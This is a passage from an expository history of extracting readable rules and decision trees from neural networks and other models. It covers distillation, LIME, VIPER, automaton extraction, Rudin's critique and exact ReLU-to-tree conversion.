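The credit studies show why it helps to choose a goal first. If the bank uses the network to make decisions and the rules to explain them, the rules need high fidelity, because otherwise the bank could give an applicant a reason unrelated to the refusal. If the bank uses the rules to make the decisions, the reasons are correct by definition, and accuracy matters most. Baesens and colleagues said they wanted to explain the network's decisions, but their main conclusion in 2001 was about concise rules with high predictive accuracy, which are more relevant to a bank that plans to replace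 the network.

### Support vector machines and ensembles

In the 2000s researchers also applied extraction to support vector machines, which had become a popular alternative to neural networks. A support vector machine separates two classes with the widest possible margin, and only certain training cases, called support vectors, determine the boundary. Most of them lie close to it. In 2005 Barakat and Diederich relabelled the support vectors with the machine's predictions and learned a tree from them. This is nearly the opposite of using prototypes, because the tree is learned mostly from cases near the boundary. By 2008 there was enough of this work for Diederich to edit a book about it.

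Researchers also applied extraction to ensembles, which combine the answers of several models. TREPAN had already extracted a tree from 20 networks that voted. Zhou and two colleagues published a method for ensembles in 2003, and Dancey also tested ExTree on them. Extraction is more useful for ensembles than for single networks, since ensembles tend to be more accurate and even harder to read. A decompositional method would have to extract rules from every network and then describe the vote, while a pedagogical method can treat the whole ensemble as one black box.

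### Why the work declined

El Mekkaoui and colleagues searched for every published method of extracting rules from feedforward networks and found 89 papers describing 81 different methods. The first dates from 1988. Many papers followed in the 1990s, then the number fell, and it recovered only recently. The reviewers suggest that the decline was "possibly due to reduced interest in neural networks", but they don't test this explanation.

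There is a good case that rule extraction declined because people stopped using neural networks and so had no need to explain them. Extraction is worthwhile only if a network predicts better than a model people can already read, as both Craven and Zhou argued. By the mid-2000s networks had strong competitors. In a large 2006 comparison by Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, boosted trees and random forests, which combine many decision trees, performed better overall than neural networks. The later recovery of interest in extraction also fits this explanation, since it came after deep networks had become successful.

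But boosted trees, random forests and support vector machines are hard to read too, so the need for explanations didn't disappear, and some of the work moved to other models. The review covers only feedforward networks, so it excludes methods for support vector machines and recurrent networks. It also excludes fuzzy rules and papers that only apply an existing method. The count therefore measures new methods for feedforward networks, and would miss a bank or hospital that used TREPAN in 2005.

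The count may also miss some methods from the years of decline. The review's table of methods based on trees and similar models includes TREPAN, ANN-DT and CRED, but omits DecText (2002) and ExTree (2004). Two missing methods make little difference to a total of 81, but they could matter to a count of the few published in a single year. The medical review's finding that studies of interpretability increased between 1994 and 2020 also suggests that the count may be incomplete. However, that review also covers applications and other kinds of model, so the two reviews can both be right.

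Diederich, Tickle and Geva (2010), in *Quo Vadis?*, noted that after two decades of research, data-mining software generally didn't include rule extraction, and that commercial success might still be some way off. They blamed a lack of evaluation techniques and of larger benchmark datasets. Researchers had indeed compared methods on different data since the 1990s, so outsiders had little basis for choosing among the several dozen available. Anyone who wanted a readable model could use C4.5 or CART without training a network first.

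Golea's proof that extraction is often NP-hard seems a less likely cause of the decline. It appeared in 1996, and researchers kept publishing new methods for years after. The proof also doesn't rule out approximations, which researchers had relied on from the start.

Loss of interest in neural networks does not fully explain the decline of extraction, because extraction did not recover as soon as networks did. Deep networks were clearly succeeding at speech and image recognition by 2012, yet Zilke (2015), in *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, found no extraction method that had been explicitly tested on one. Most researchers had worked with networks with a single hidden layer, and hardly any papers mentioned deep ones. TREPAN and the other pedagogical methods could have run on a deep network without major changes, but their trees would still have had to test the network's inputs.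 For an image, those inputs are individual pixels, and a test such as "pixel 312 is darker than 0.4" explains almost nothing, even though it is easy to read.

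## Training simpler models to copy complex ones, 2006 onwards

TREPAN learned only from a network's outputs, so its approach works for any model that can be queried. In the late 1990s researchers also applied it to ensembles of trees. From 2006 it spread widely, at first as a way to make models smaller and faster rather than easier to understand.

### Copying an ensemble

Leo Breiman, who had helped create CART, invented bagging, which grows many trees on random resamples of the data and combines their predictions by vote. Such an ensemble is usually more accurate than a single tree, but a hundred trees are too many for a person to follow. In "Born Again Trees" (1996), Breiman and Nong Shang generated new cases, labelled them with the ensemble's predictions and grew a single tree on them.

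Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, criticize the born-again trees algorithm for generating cases without regard to the node it is working on, then keeping only those that reach it. If every test splits the cases evenly, only one in 1,024 reaches a node ten tests down, so getting 1,000 cases there means generating about a million. TREPAN avoided this by drawing cases that already satisfied the tests above a node.

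Domingos (1998) did something similar with rules. His method, CMM, bags the rule-learning program C4.5RULES and uses the resulting ensemble to label a large number of generated examples. It then runs C4.5RULES again on these and the original examples together. On 26 datasets, CMM kept an average of 60% of bagging's gain in accuracy. If a single rule set were right on 80% of cases and the ensemble on 85%, that would mean 83% for CMM. Its rule sets were typically two to six times as complex as those C4.5RULES learned directly.

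Domingos wanted a learner whose output was accurate, stable and comprehensible, and describing the ensemble was only a means to that end. CMM therefore kept the correct classes of the original examples, whereas TREPAN replaced them with the network's predictions. In Zhou's later terms, Domingos extracted rules *using* an ensemble, while Craven extracted a tree *for* a network.

### From readable copies to small ones

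In "Model Compression" (2006), Cristian Bucilă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil addressed a different problem with ensembles, that the best ones were too big and slow for many uses, such as a hearing aid with little computing power. They labelled artificial cases with an ensemble's predictions and trained a single small neural network on them. The network was often about as accurate as the ensemble and roughly a thousand times smaller.

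In 2006 the neural network was the simpler copy of a more complicated model, whereas in 1995 it had been the complicated model that needed a simpler copy. Nobody intended to read the network, so comprehensibility was no longer a criterion.

The artificial cases had to be realistic. TREPAN drew each feature's value separately, which had produced cases describing telephone lines unlike any real ones. Bucilă and colleagues paired each training case with its nearest neighbour and randomly exchanged some of their values, adding noise to numerical values. Because neighbours are similar, the new cases preserve most of the dependencies between features.

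*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the approach its current name, distillation. The copy learns from the original model's probability for every class, not only from the most likely class. A network that recognises a BMW also gives tiny probabilities to the wrong answers, but the probability for a garbage truck is far higher than for a carrot. The ratios between these probabilities contain information about how the network generalises, but the probabilities themselves are too small to affect training much.

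Caruana's group had got around this by copying the scores from which a network calculates its probabilities. Hinton and colleagues instead raised the "temperature" T in the formula that turns the network's score zᵢ for each class into a probability:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Suppose the scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 4 and 0:

| Temperature | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot |
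|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| 5 | 69.6% | 21.0% | 9.4% |

The copy learns these softer probabilities at the same high temperature, then makes its predictions at a temperature of 1.

At very high temperatures, distillation amounts to copying the scores themselves, so it includes the score matching of Caruana's group as a special case. Training changes the copy's score zᵢ in proportion to (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T, where qᵢ is the copy's probability and pᵢ is the original model's. When T is large, exp(zᵢ/T) is close to 1 + zᵢ/T. If the scores for each case also average zero over the N classes, the expression is approximately (zᵢ − vᵢ)/(NT²), where vᵢ is the original's score, and it is zero only when the two scores match.

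Hinton, Vinyals and Dean tested distillation on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. A large network made 67 errors, and a smaller one trained normally made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the data used to train the smaller network. After they corrected its bias against the missing class, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It could only have learned about 3s from the probability of a 3 that the large network assigned to images of other digits.

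Such probabilities could have helped Craven in 1996. TREPAN's trees disagreed with the exchange-rate and elevator networks mostly when the network's output only slightly favored one class over another, and a class label doesn't show how small the margin was.

Distillation is still used mainly to make models smaller and cheaper to run. In January 2025, for instance, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller language models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its reasoning model R1. The smaller models learned from whole written answers. They are networks with billions of weights, so they are no easier to interpret than other language models of their size.

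### Back to trees

In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) again used distillation to understand neural networks. They suggested training a tree to mimic the network instead of trying to work out what individual hidden units do.

Their tree is "soft", meaning that each test gives a probability of going right instead of a definite answer:

p = σ(β(x·w + b)),

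where σ is the logistic function, x is the list of inputs, w and b are learned weights and a bias, and β controls how sharp the decision is. Each leaf has a fixed probability for every class. The smooth tests let ordinary network training adjust the whole tree at once, whereas CART and TREPAN choose one test at a time. Training tended to get stuck when a test sent nearly everything the same way, so Frosst and Hinton added a penalty for uneven splits, which weakens lower in the tree.

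| Model | Accuracy on MNIST | Errors per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 99.21% | 79 |
| Soft tree trained with the network's predictions | 96.76% | 324 |
| Soft tree trained on the data alone | 94.45% | 555 |

Copying the network closed about half the gap. It helped less on a dataset of capital letters, where it raised the tree's accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0%, while the ensemble of networks that the tree copied reached 95.9%.

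Frosst and Hinton don't report fidelity, but the error rates imply that the MNIST tree and network agree on between 96.0% and 97.6% of test digits. Accuracy matters more than fidelity here because Frosst and Hinton intended the tree to replace the network.

It's less clear that people can read the tree. To explain one prediction, a reader looks at the tests on the path to the leaf. Each test has a weight for each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, so a path through the eight-level tree contains 6,272 weights. Frosst and Hinton display the weights of each test as an image, and some of these images are informative. One test only has to separate 3s from 8s, and its image shows the two areas where extra ink would close a 3 into an 8. On Connect 4, the first test separates games played towards the edges of the board from games played in the centre. But each test is still a weighted sum of all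 the inputs, which is also what a hidden unit computes. The tree is easier to read than a network because the reader has only eight tests to look at, in order, and each applies directly to the input.

### Explaining one case at a time

If no readable copy fits a whole model, one may still fit the model's behaviour near a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which works like this for a text classifier:

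1. Make many altered versions of the document, each with some words removed.
2. Run the classifier on every version.
3. Give each version a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a weighted sum of at most K words that predicts the classifier's output on these versions as closely as possible.

For images, LIME greys out patches instead of removing words. A test on a single pixel means nothing to a reader, whereas a patch might show an ear or a guitar's fretboard.

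The five-input unit shows how much an explanation depends on the case. It outputs 1 when x1 and at least 2 of {x2, x3, not-x5} are true. In a case where only x1 and x2 are true, with all altered versions weighted equally, the best fit is −0.25 + 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2, so the two inputs look equally important. If x3 is also true, the best fit is −0.25 + 0.75·x1 + 0.25·x2 + 0.25·x3, and x1 counts three times as much as x2. Each fit is reasonable near its own case, but neither includes x5, because LIME in this form only removes things that are present. In the first case, switching x5 on would change the output to 0.

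Ribeiro and colleagues tested explanations on people, which researchers in rule extraction had rarely done. One classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and was right on 94% of test posts. LIME's explanations showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. It was right on 57.3% of new web pages about the same subjects. A second version, trained without many of the misleading words, scored lower on the original test (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). Most participants recruited online picked this better classifier after seeing explanations, although it had the lower test score.

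In another experiment, they deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using pictures in which every wolf stood on snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with them:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 | 25 |

No comparison group saw the pictures twice without explanations, so some students might have noticed the snow anyway. The change is still large, and the students found a real fault in the model, as Craven had hoped readers of extracted trees would.

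*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies sources of uncertainty in how LIME fits explanations. For example, LIME picks the altered versions at random, so two runs on the same case can produce different lists of words. Greyed-out images are unlike real photographs, so its explanation can reflect how a network treats unrealistic cases, as TREPAN's did with the telephone lines. Checking a whole model also requires looking at many explanations, so Ribeiro and colleagues select a small set of cases that together cover the most important features.

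### A tree for the whole model again

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, returned to trees that describe a whole model. Their algorithm fits a mixture of bell curves to the training data, draws new cases that satisfy the tests above a node, and labels them with the model's predictions. Because the mixture can represent groups of cases with different typical values, it captures some of the dependencies between features that TREPAN ignored by drawing each feature's value separately. They also proved that, as the number of samples grows, the extracted tree converges to the one the same procedure would grow from unlimited data.

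More samples made the trees more consistent in practice too. In the revised paper, Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from one model that predicts diabetes risk. With 20,000 samples, an average of 67% of corresponding nodes in two trees had exactly the same test, compared with 25% for born-again trees. Because the model stayed the same, all the differences between trees came from the extraction. They also asked 46 graduate students to answer questions about the models, and the students did at least as well with the trees as with rule lists or similar formats.

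In their most useful experiments, they looked for known faults. They trained a model to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months and wrongly included the time until it returned as an input. This input appeared in all ten extracted trees and was the first test in six of them.

A second experiment shows that a feature's absence from a tree is weak evidence that the model's predictions don't depend on it. Ten models predicted students' grades, with gender as one of the inputs. Gender appeared in seven of the ten trees, and those models' predictions differed between male and female students by an average of 0.49 points out of 20. The other three trees didn't include gender, but their models' predictions still differed by an average of 0.25 points.

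### Trees that play games

Copying a policy, a model that chooses actions, is harder than copying a classifier because each action affects which situation comes next, as it did for Craven's elevator tree. One wrong move can lead the tree into situations that the network never reached and that the tree was therefore not trained on.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, dealt with the problem in VIPER. It builds on DAGGER, an algorithm from 2011 for learning by imitation:

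1. Let the network play, and record each situation with the action it chose.
2. Grow a tree from these records with CART.
3. Let the tree play, and record what the network would have done in each situation the tree reaches.
4. Add these to the earlier records and grow a new tree.
5. Repeat, then keep the tree that plays best.

VIPER adds a focus on situations where a mistake would lose the most reward. Many game-playing networks estimate the future reward from each action. VIPER weights each situation by the difference between the network's expected reward and the reward after the worst action. If three actions are worth 20, 19.9 and 19.8, the weight is 0.2 and a mistake hardly matters. If they are worth 20, 19 and 5, the weight is 15, so VIPER samples that situation 75 times as often.

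Bastani and colleagues use an invented game to show that fidelity can be a very misleading measure of how well a copied policy performs. The best policy goes left along a corridor and turns down at one particular spot to collect the full reward. A copy that always goes left differs from it only at that spot, but misses the turn and earns nothing. Another copy, which always goes right, disagrees with the best policy at nearly every step but earns a reward almost as large at the other end of the corridor.

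On the video game Pong, VIPER needed far smaller trees than DAGGER to reach the same score (21 is perfect):

| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAGGER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

The trees didn't work from the screen image. Their inputs were numbers such as the position and speed of the ball.

A tree with 769 nodes contains 384 tests, so few people would call it readable, but Bastani and colleagues wanted trees because a computer can prove things about them. For each of five situations, they measured in under three seconds how far the inputs could change without changing the tree's action. On a comparable neural network, the verification program Reluplex took 12 to 649 seconds for four of these situations and didn't finish the fifth within an hour.

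They also extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong in which a single player keeps the ball off the bottom of the screen. The tree achieved a perfect score, as the network had. A solver then searched every possible start and found one where the tree loses, because the paddle swings back and forth near the edge of the screen and can miss the ball. The network handled that start correctly, so the copying had introduced the fault. Adding one test to the tree fixed it, as did slightly lengthening the paddle, and the solver proved that the repaired versions never lose. The proof covers only the tree, so it is useful only to someone willing to use the tree instead of the network.

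On cart-pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, a tree with one test matched the network's perfect score. Harder control problems need much larger trees. For half-cheetah, a simulated running animal, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network.

*MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several agents acting together. Two other papers favour learning the tree policy directly. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that the extracted tree performs poorly when no tree approximates the original policy well, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees don't give the best possible balance of size and performance.

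### Who cited TREPAN

Much of this work resembles Craven and Shavlik's, but their reference lists suggest that most of these researchers didn't build on it:

| Work | Main sources for the idea of copying | Craven and Shavlik |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton and colleagues, 2015 | Bucilă and colleagues | Not cited |
| Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016 | None singled out | Cited in passing |
| Bastani and colleagues, 2017 | Methods for specific kinds of model | Not cited |
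| Frosst and Hinton, 2017 | Bucilă and colleagues, Hinton and colleagues | Not cited |
| Bastani and colleagues, 2018 | Bucilă and colleagues, Hinton and colleagues, DAGGER | Not cited |

Ribeiro and colleagues mention the TREPAN paper as one of several that train a readable model on another model's predictions, and contrast its global approximation with LIME's local one. Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018), in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, list LIME as a recent example of the pedagogical approach that Craven and Shavlik introduced in 1994. This classification is fair, but it describes a resemblance rather than LIME's origin.

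The gaps led to some claims of novelty that don't hold up. In 2017 Bastani and colleagues contrasted their black-box method with earlier ones that relied on the internal structure of a particular kind of model, although TREPAN had needed only a network's outputs. In 2018 they wrote that earlier work on copying models into trees had focused on supervised learning (learning from examples with known answers), but Craven had extracted his elevator tree from a network trained by reinforcement learning. Frosst and Hinton likewise suggested using the network to label extra or synthetic cases because so little data reaches the lower parts of a tree. TREPAN had done this for the same reason.

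Researchers may have known of TREPAN even if they didn't cite it. Distillation also added ideas that TREPAN lacked, including soft probabilities, and VIPER's way of sampling situations came from research on imitation learning.

### Automata without dividing up the network

Research on recurrent networks was more continuous. In 2018 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav used Angluin's 1987 algorithm to extract automata from these networks, and compared the results with those of Omlin and Giles's older method.

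Angluin's algorithm finds states by asking how strings continue. Two beginnings lead to different states if some ending makes the network accept one and reject the other. Take a network that accepts only strings without three 0s in a row:

| Beginning | Add nothing | Add 0 | Add 00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 0 | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| 00 | Accept | Reject | Reject |
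| 000 | Reject | Reject | Reject |

The four rows differ, so the automaton needs at least four states. The prefix "1" has the same row as the empty string, so it leads to the same state. Filling in each entry takes one run of the network. This method defines states by their future outputs, which Kolen had criticized the older methods for failing to do.

The difficult part is the equivalence query, which checks whether the finished automaton matches the network on every string. Weiss and colleagues answered it approximately by dividing the network's activations into a few regions to form a rough model of the network, then comparing that model with the automaton. When the two disagree on a string, running the network on it shows which is wrong. If the automaton is wrong, Angluin's algorithm uses the string as a counterexample to correct it. Otherwise, the regions were too coarse, and the program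 splits one of them.

A poor division can therefore delay the search or end it too early, but it can't add a false state to the automaton. Agreement between the two models doesn't prove that either matches the network, and if no finite automaton describes the network, the search may never finish. Even an unfinished search can be useful. Weiss and colleagues trained one network to recognise a simple form of email address, and it made no mistakes on its test set, but their search for counterexamples quickly found short strings that the network wrongly accepted.

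Trees have no equally convenient algorithm. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) proves that a program can turn a network into a decision tree in polynomial time if it can also look inside the network. The proof assumes that for every path starting at the root of the tree, a weighted sum of the network's internal activations shows whether a case follows that path. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks satisfy this assumption.

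### Rudin's objection

In 2019 Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that when the stakes are high, researchers should stop explaining black-box models and, in the words of her paper's title, "use interpretable models instead".

Rudin's first argument is that a separate explanation must sometimes be wrong. If it matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original. If it agrees on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a user can't tell which cases those are. By this standard, TREPAN's 96%-fidelity heart-disease trees would misdescribe the network's decision for one patient in 25.

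A copy can also agree with the network on every case while using different inputs. In NeuroRule's data, for instance, commission could substitute for salary, so a network could rely on one while a copy with 100% fidelity used only the other.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica couldn't see how it worked, so they approximated it with a simple statistical model and concluded that its scores depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that this conclusion is about the approximation and doesn't necessarily apply to COMPAS. If the relationship between age and COMPAS scores is a curve but the approximation uses a straight line, some of the effect of age can appear as an effect of race when the racial groups differ in age.

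Rudin's second argument is that the black box is often unnecessary. A learned list of three rules predicts an arrest within two years if a defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Rudin reports that this list is about as accurate as COMPAS. She argues more generally that if many different models fit a dataset about equally well, there is a good chance that at least one is readable.

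This is a strong objection to using a copy to give the official reason for a decision, such as a bank's refusal of a loan, but it doesn't rule out several other uses of copying.

One use of copying is to train a readable model that people then use in place of the network. Frosst and Hinton's distilled tree was more accurate than a tree trained directly on the data, and so were TREPAN's trees on most of Craven's tasks. VIPER's tree is also meant to be run in place of the network. This practice fits Rudin's advice to use interpretable models, since the black box serves only as a training aid.

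Another use for a copy is to look for faults in a model that the investigator can't replace, where the copy only has to suggest what to check. A tree that begins with "time until the cancer returned" points to a problem, and someone can confirm it by changing that input and running the original model. A misleading copy wastes some time and may miss a fault, as the three trees without gender did, but it doesn't produce a false conclusion if the investigator tests each suspicion on the original model.

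The case for training a readable model directly is also weaker for images. In *Making decision trees accurate again*, Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020) report that decision trees trail neural networks by up to 40% in accuracy on image datasets. Their hybrid turns a network's last layer into a tree of choices, such as animal, then carnivore, then dog. Its accuracy stays within 2% of a network's on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A reader can follow those choices, but a deep network still determines whether the picture contains an animal. Rudin accepts that images need different methods from tables of data, and favours networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training images, so that the comparison is the explanation.

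*Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (Dao and Lee, 2020) lists both trees and rules as hard to scale, because trees extracted from deep networks have complex structures and the rules are hard to keep track of.

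## Reading rules and trees from inside deep networks, 2016 onwards

Unlike trees that copy a network's answers, decompositional methods show what the network's hidden units contribute. Most of these methods could handle only one hidden layer, but from 2016 researchers extended them to deep networks. Later studies of transformers, the networks behind language models, used rules and trees in a similar way.

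### One layer at a time

DeepRED, which Zilke and colleagues published in 2016, extends CRED to any number of hidden layers. As in CRED, C4.5 first learns a tree that predicts the class from the last hidden layer. For each test in that tree, it learns another tree that predicts the test's result from the previous layer, and it repeats this back through the network until the tests use only the network's inputs. DeepRED then merges the rules layer by layer, starting from the output, and deletes contradictions and redundant conditions after each merge.

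The number of rules can grow very quickly during merging. Suppose a class has one rule with two tests on the last hidden layer, and every test on a hidden unit expands into three rules with two tests each. Without any deletions, merging gives:

| Hidden layers | Merged rules | Tests in each rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 729 | 8 |
| 3 | 4,782,969 | 16 |

Deletions help a lot, but DeepRED still often fails to finish. Zilke and colleagues tried it on five small networks with various settings. Of 141 runs, 65 exceeded the limits of 10 gigabytes of memory or 24 hours, and most of these ran out of memory. The hardest case was a network with 784 inputs but only 15 hidden units that separated handwritten 1s from other digits. DeepRED finished 4 of 21 runs on it, and only after a pruning step had removed the less important inputs.

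DeepRED did best on a network that Zilke and colleagues built by hand, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its eight inputs are true. The network compares the inputs in pairs, then compares the results in pairs. C4.5, trained only on the network's answers to 150 of the 256 possible inputs, did no better than chance on the rest. DeepRED used the same 150 inputs and extracted rules that matched the network on all the others.

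A version with four inputs shows why. Four of the 16 possible inputs are enough:

| Input | Do the first two differ? | Do the last two differ? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0011 | No | No | 0 |
| 1101 | No | Yes | 1 |
| 1000 | Yes | No | 1 |
| 0110 | Yes | Yes | 0 |

These cases include every combination of values for each pair of inputs and every combination of the two intermediate results. DeepRED can therefore learn each comparison correctly from only a quarter of the possible input combinations.

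The final rules for eight inputs are still unreadable. Changing any input changes the answer, so every rule must include all eight, and the full set has 128 rules with 1,024 conditions. Before merging, the rules have only 28 conditions, because they describe seven comparisons, each with two rules of two conditions. Merging removes the intermediate results that made this shorter description possible.

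On an artificial problem that involved comparing two continuous inputs, DeepRED's best rules beat those C4.5 learned from the network's outputs, mainly because they were much shorter. On a similar problem that suited trees better, C4.5's rules were shorter and more faithful to the network. Looking inside a network therefore helps most when its hidden units compute something a tree can't easily express.

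Some of the same group then retrained deep networks to make it easier to extract rules from them (González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz, *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*). Several researchers had also changed networks for this purpose in the 1990s.

### Training a network to suit a small tree

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, made the size of the extracted tree part of the training objective. Their method, tree regularisation, which they presented at a conference in 2018, minimises

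λ·Ω(W) + the network's error on the training data,

where W stands for the network's weights. To calculate Ω(W), the program grows a tree that imitates the network and counts how many tests an average case passes through. If 90% of cases need two tests and 10% need twelve, Ω is 3. The number λ sets how much a short path matters compared with accuracy.

Backpropagation can't use Ω directly because Ω has no useful gradient. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves the tree as it was, and a slightly larger one may suddenly change it. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second, small network to estimate Ω from the weights, using 50 to 100 sets of weights for which they had already grown the tree. This estimate is smooth enough for backpropagation.

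They tested the method on recurrent networks, using records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis and 53,236 patients with HIV, as well as speech recordings. When the trees had to be small, these networks predicted better than both networks with standard penalties on their weights and trees learned directly from the data. The extracted trees agreed with their networks on 81% to 93% of test cases. Like earlier fidelity figures, these are hard to judge without knowing how often a network predicts the more common outcome.

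A doctor who treats sepsis looked at two of the trees. The doctor found it sensible that one used measures of breathing to predict which patients would need a ventilator. The other predicted high mortality for some young patients with no organ failure and low mortality for some with organ failure, which prompted ideas about how factors missing from the data might have affected training. But trees for deaths in hospital had the lowest fidelity in the study, so the odd predictions could also have come from the tree rather than the network.

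Craven's objection to special training also applies here, since the tree describes a network that the penalty has simplified. Wu and colleagues reply that networks with different weights often predict about equally well, so one might as well train a readable one. This was only partly possible in their experiments. For the ventilator task, one network that predicted well needed a tree with an average path of 60 tests, while they considered 25 the most that people could practically work through by hand. Combining the network with a simpler model reduced the average to 28.

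In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu and Parbhoo (2019) allowed a separate tree for each group of cases that people define in advance. This helps when no single small tree fits the whole network.

### When a network is exactly a tree

Most deep networks now use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, instead of logistic ones. A ReLU is on when its total is above zero, and it then outputs that total. Otherwise it is off and outputs 0. Older methods had to approximate units as on or off, but for a ReLU the distinction is exact.

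For example, a network might have one input, x, and two ReLUs whose totals are x and x − 1. The output unit's total is the first ReLU's activation minus twice the second's, minus 0.5, and the class is 1 if this total is above zero.

| x | First unit | Second unit | Output total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | Off | Off | −0.5 |
| Above 0, up to 1 | On | Off | x − 0.5 |
| Above 1 | On | On | 1.5 − x |

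The fourth pattern, with only the second unit on, can't occur because x would have to be above 1 and at most 0. The table is already a decision tree that tests whether x is above 0, then whether x is above 1, and applies a linear function at each leaf. The network gives class 1 when x is between 0.5 and 1.5.

The same argument works for more inputs and layers. For one hidden layer, leaving out the biases, the output total is

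W₂·A·W₁·x,

where W₁ and W₂ hold the weights and A is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Once A is fixed, the whole expression is a weighted sum of the inputs. The total of a unit in the next layer is then also a weighted sum of the inputs, so whether it is on becomes one more test in the tree.

In *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (2022), Aytekin describes this conversion for several kinds of network, including recurrent ones. Aytekin claims it works for any activation function, but smooth ones such as the logistic function require a tree with infinitely many branches, which Aytekin admits may not be useful. The conversion of ReLU networks wasn't entirely new. Aytekin lists four earlier works with similar results, and *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) describes one of them, Nguyen's "Exact Convertible Decision Tree".

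Aytekin's best example is a network with one input, trained to calculate x² for values between −2.5 and 2.5. It has four hidden units of a type similar to ReLUs, so the full tree has 16 leaves. Removing impossible paths leaves five:

| x | Network's output |
|---|---|
| Below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| Above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

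This is a complete and readable description of the network, and it shows several of the network's faults. Aytekin points out that the network doesn't treat positive and negative numbers alike. At x = 0.11 it outputs about −0.23, although no square is negative. At x = 5, outside the training range, it outputs 14.5 instead of 25.

### Why an exact tree is usually unreadable

With m units, there are 2^m patterns of on and off. Many can't occur if the network has few inputs. For one hidden layer with n inputs, at most C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n) patterns are possible:

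| Inputs | Hidden units | All patterns | Most that can occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 64 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 65 |
| 5 | 64 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 8,303,633 |
| 10 | 64 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 1.8 × 10^11 |
| 784 | 64 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 1.8 × 10^19 |

Aytekin also suggests removing leaves that no training case reaches, which makes the tree much smaller but no longer exact for unusual inputs.

A single path can also be unreadable. With 784 pixels as inputs and 64 hidden units, each path has 64 tests, and each test uses a weighted sum of all the pixels. One path contains all 50,176 weights into the hidden layer, so it is as hard to read as the layer itself.

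The tests also show where units switch on, which may not be where the class changes. In the example with two units, the tree tests x at 0 and 1, but the class changes at 0.5 and 1.5. An algorithm that grows a tree from the network's outputs would search for 0.5 and 1.5 directly.

In *Locally Constant Networks*, Jaakkola and Lee prove that M units are enough to represent a tree with 2^M leaves, if the tree's tests can use weighted sums. A network can therefore store a huge tree very compactly, and converting the network back into a tree mostly undoes the compression.

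Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, get exact rules with simpler conditions by requiring every input to be a category. In their example, a network decides whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). Each tomato has exactly one colour and one size, so the totals of the two hidden ReLUs simplify to:

- 3·red + medium + big − 3
- red + medium + big − 1

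Each word counts as 1 if it is true of the tomato and 0 if not. The output unit adds the two activations and subtracts 1. For a red tomato that is medium or big, both activations are 1 and the result is 1. For any other tomato, both are 0 and the result is −1. The network is therefore equivalent to the rule "if red and not small, then ripe".

Merging rules is a problem in larger networks, as it is in DeepRED. Lal and Mithal avoid it by listing features in the same order in every rule, for example colour before size. Two rules can then apply to the same case only if the shorter one is the beginning of the longer one, so combining them gives the longer one. Five units with ten rules each therefore produce a combined list of at most the original 50 rules, before the next unit's own conditions lengthen some of them.

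The fixed order can make the list much longer than necessary, because a rule that uses one feature must also use all the earlier ones. If only the last of ten yes-or-no features matters, the list has 1,024 rules before any simplification, even though two would be enough.

### A tree for each unit of an Othello network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer networks by working out what their parts compute. Like decompositional extraction, it involves looking inside the network, but the usual aim is to explain particular parts or behaviours rather than to turn the whole network into one set of rules.

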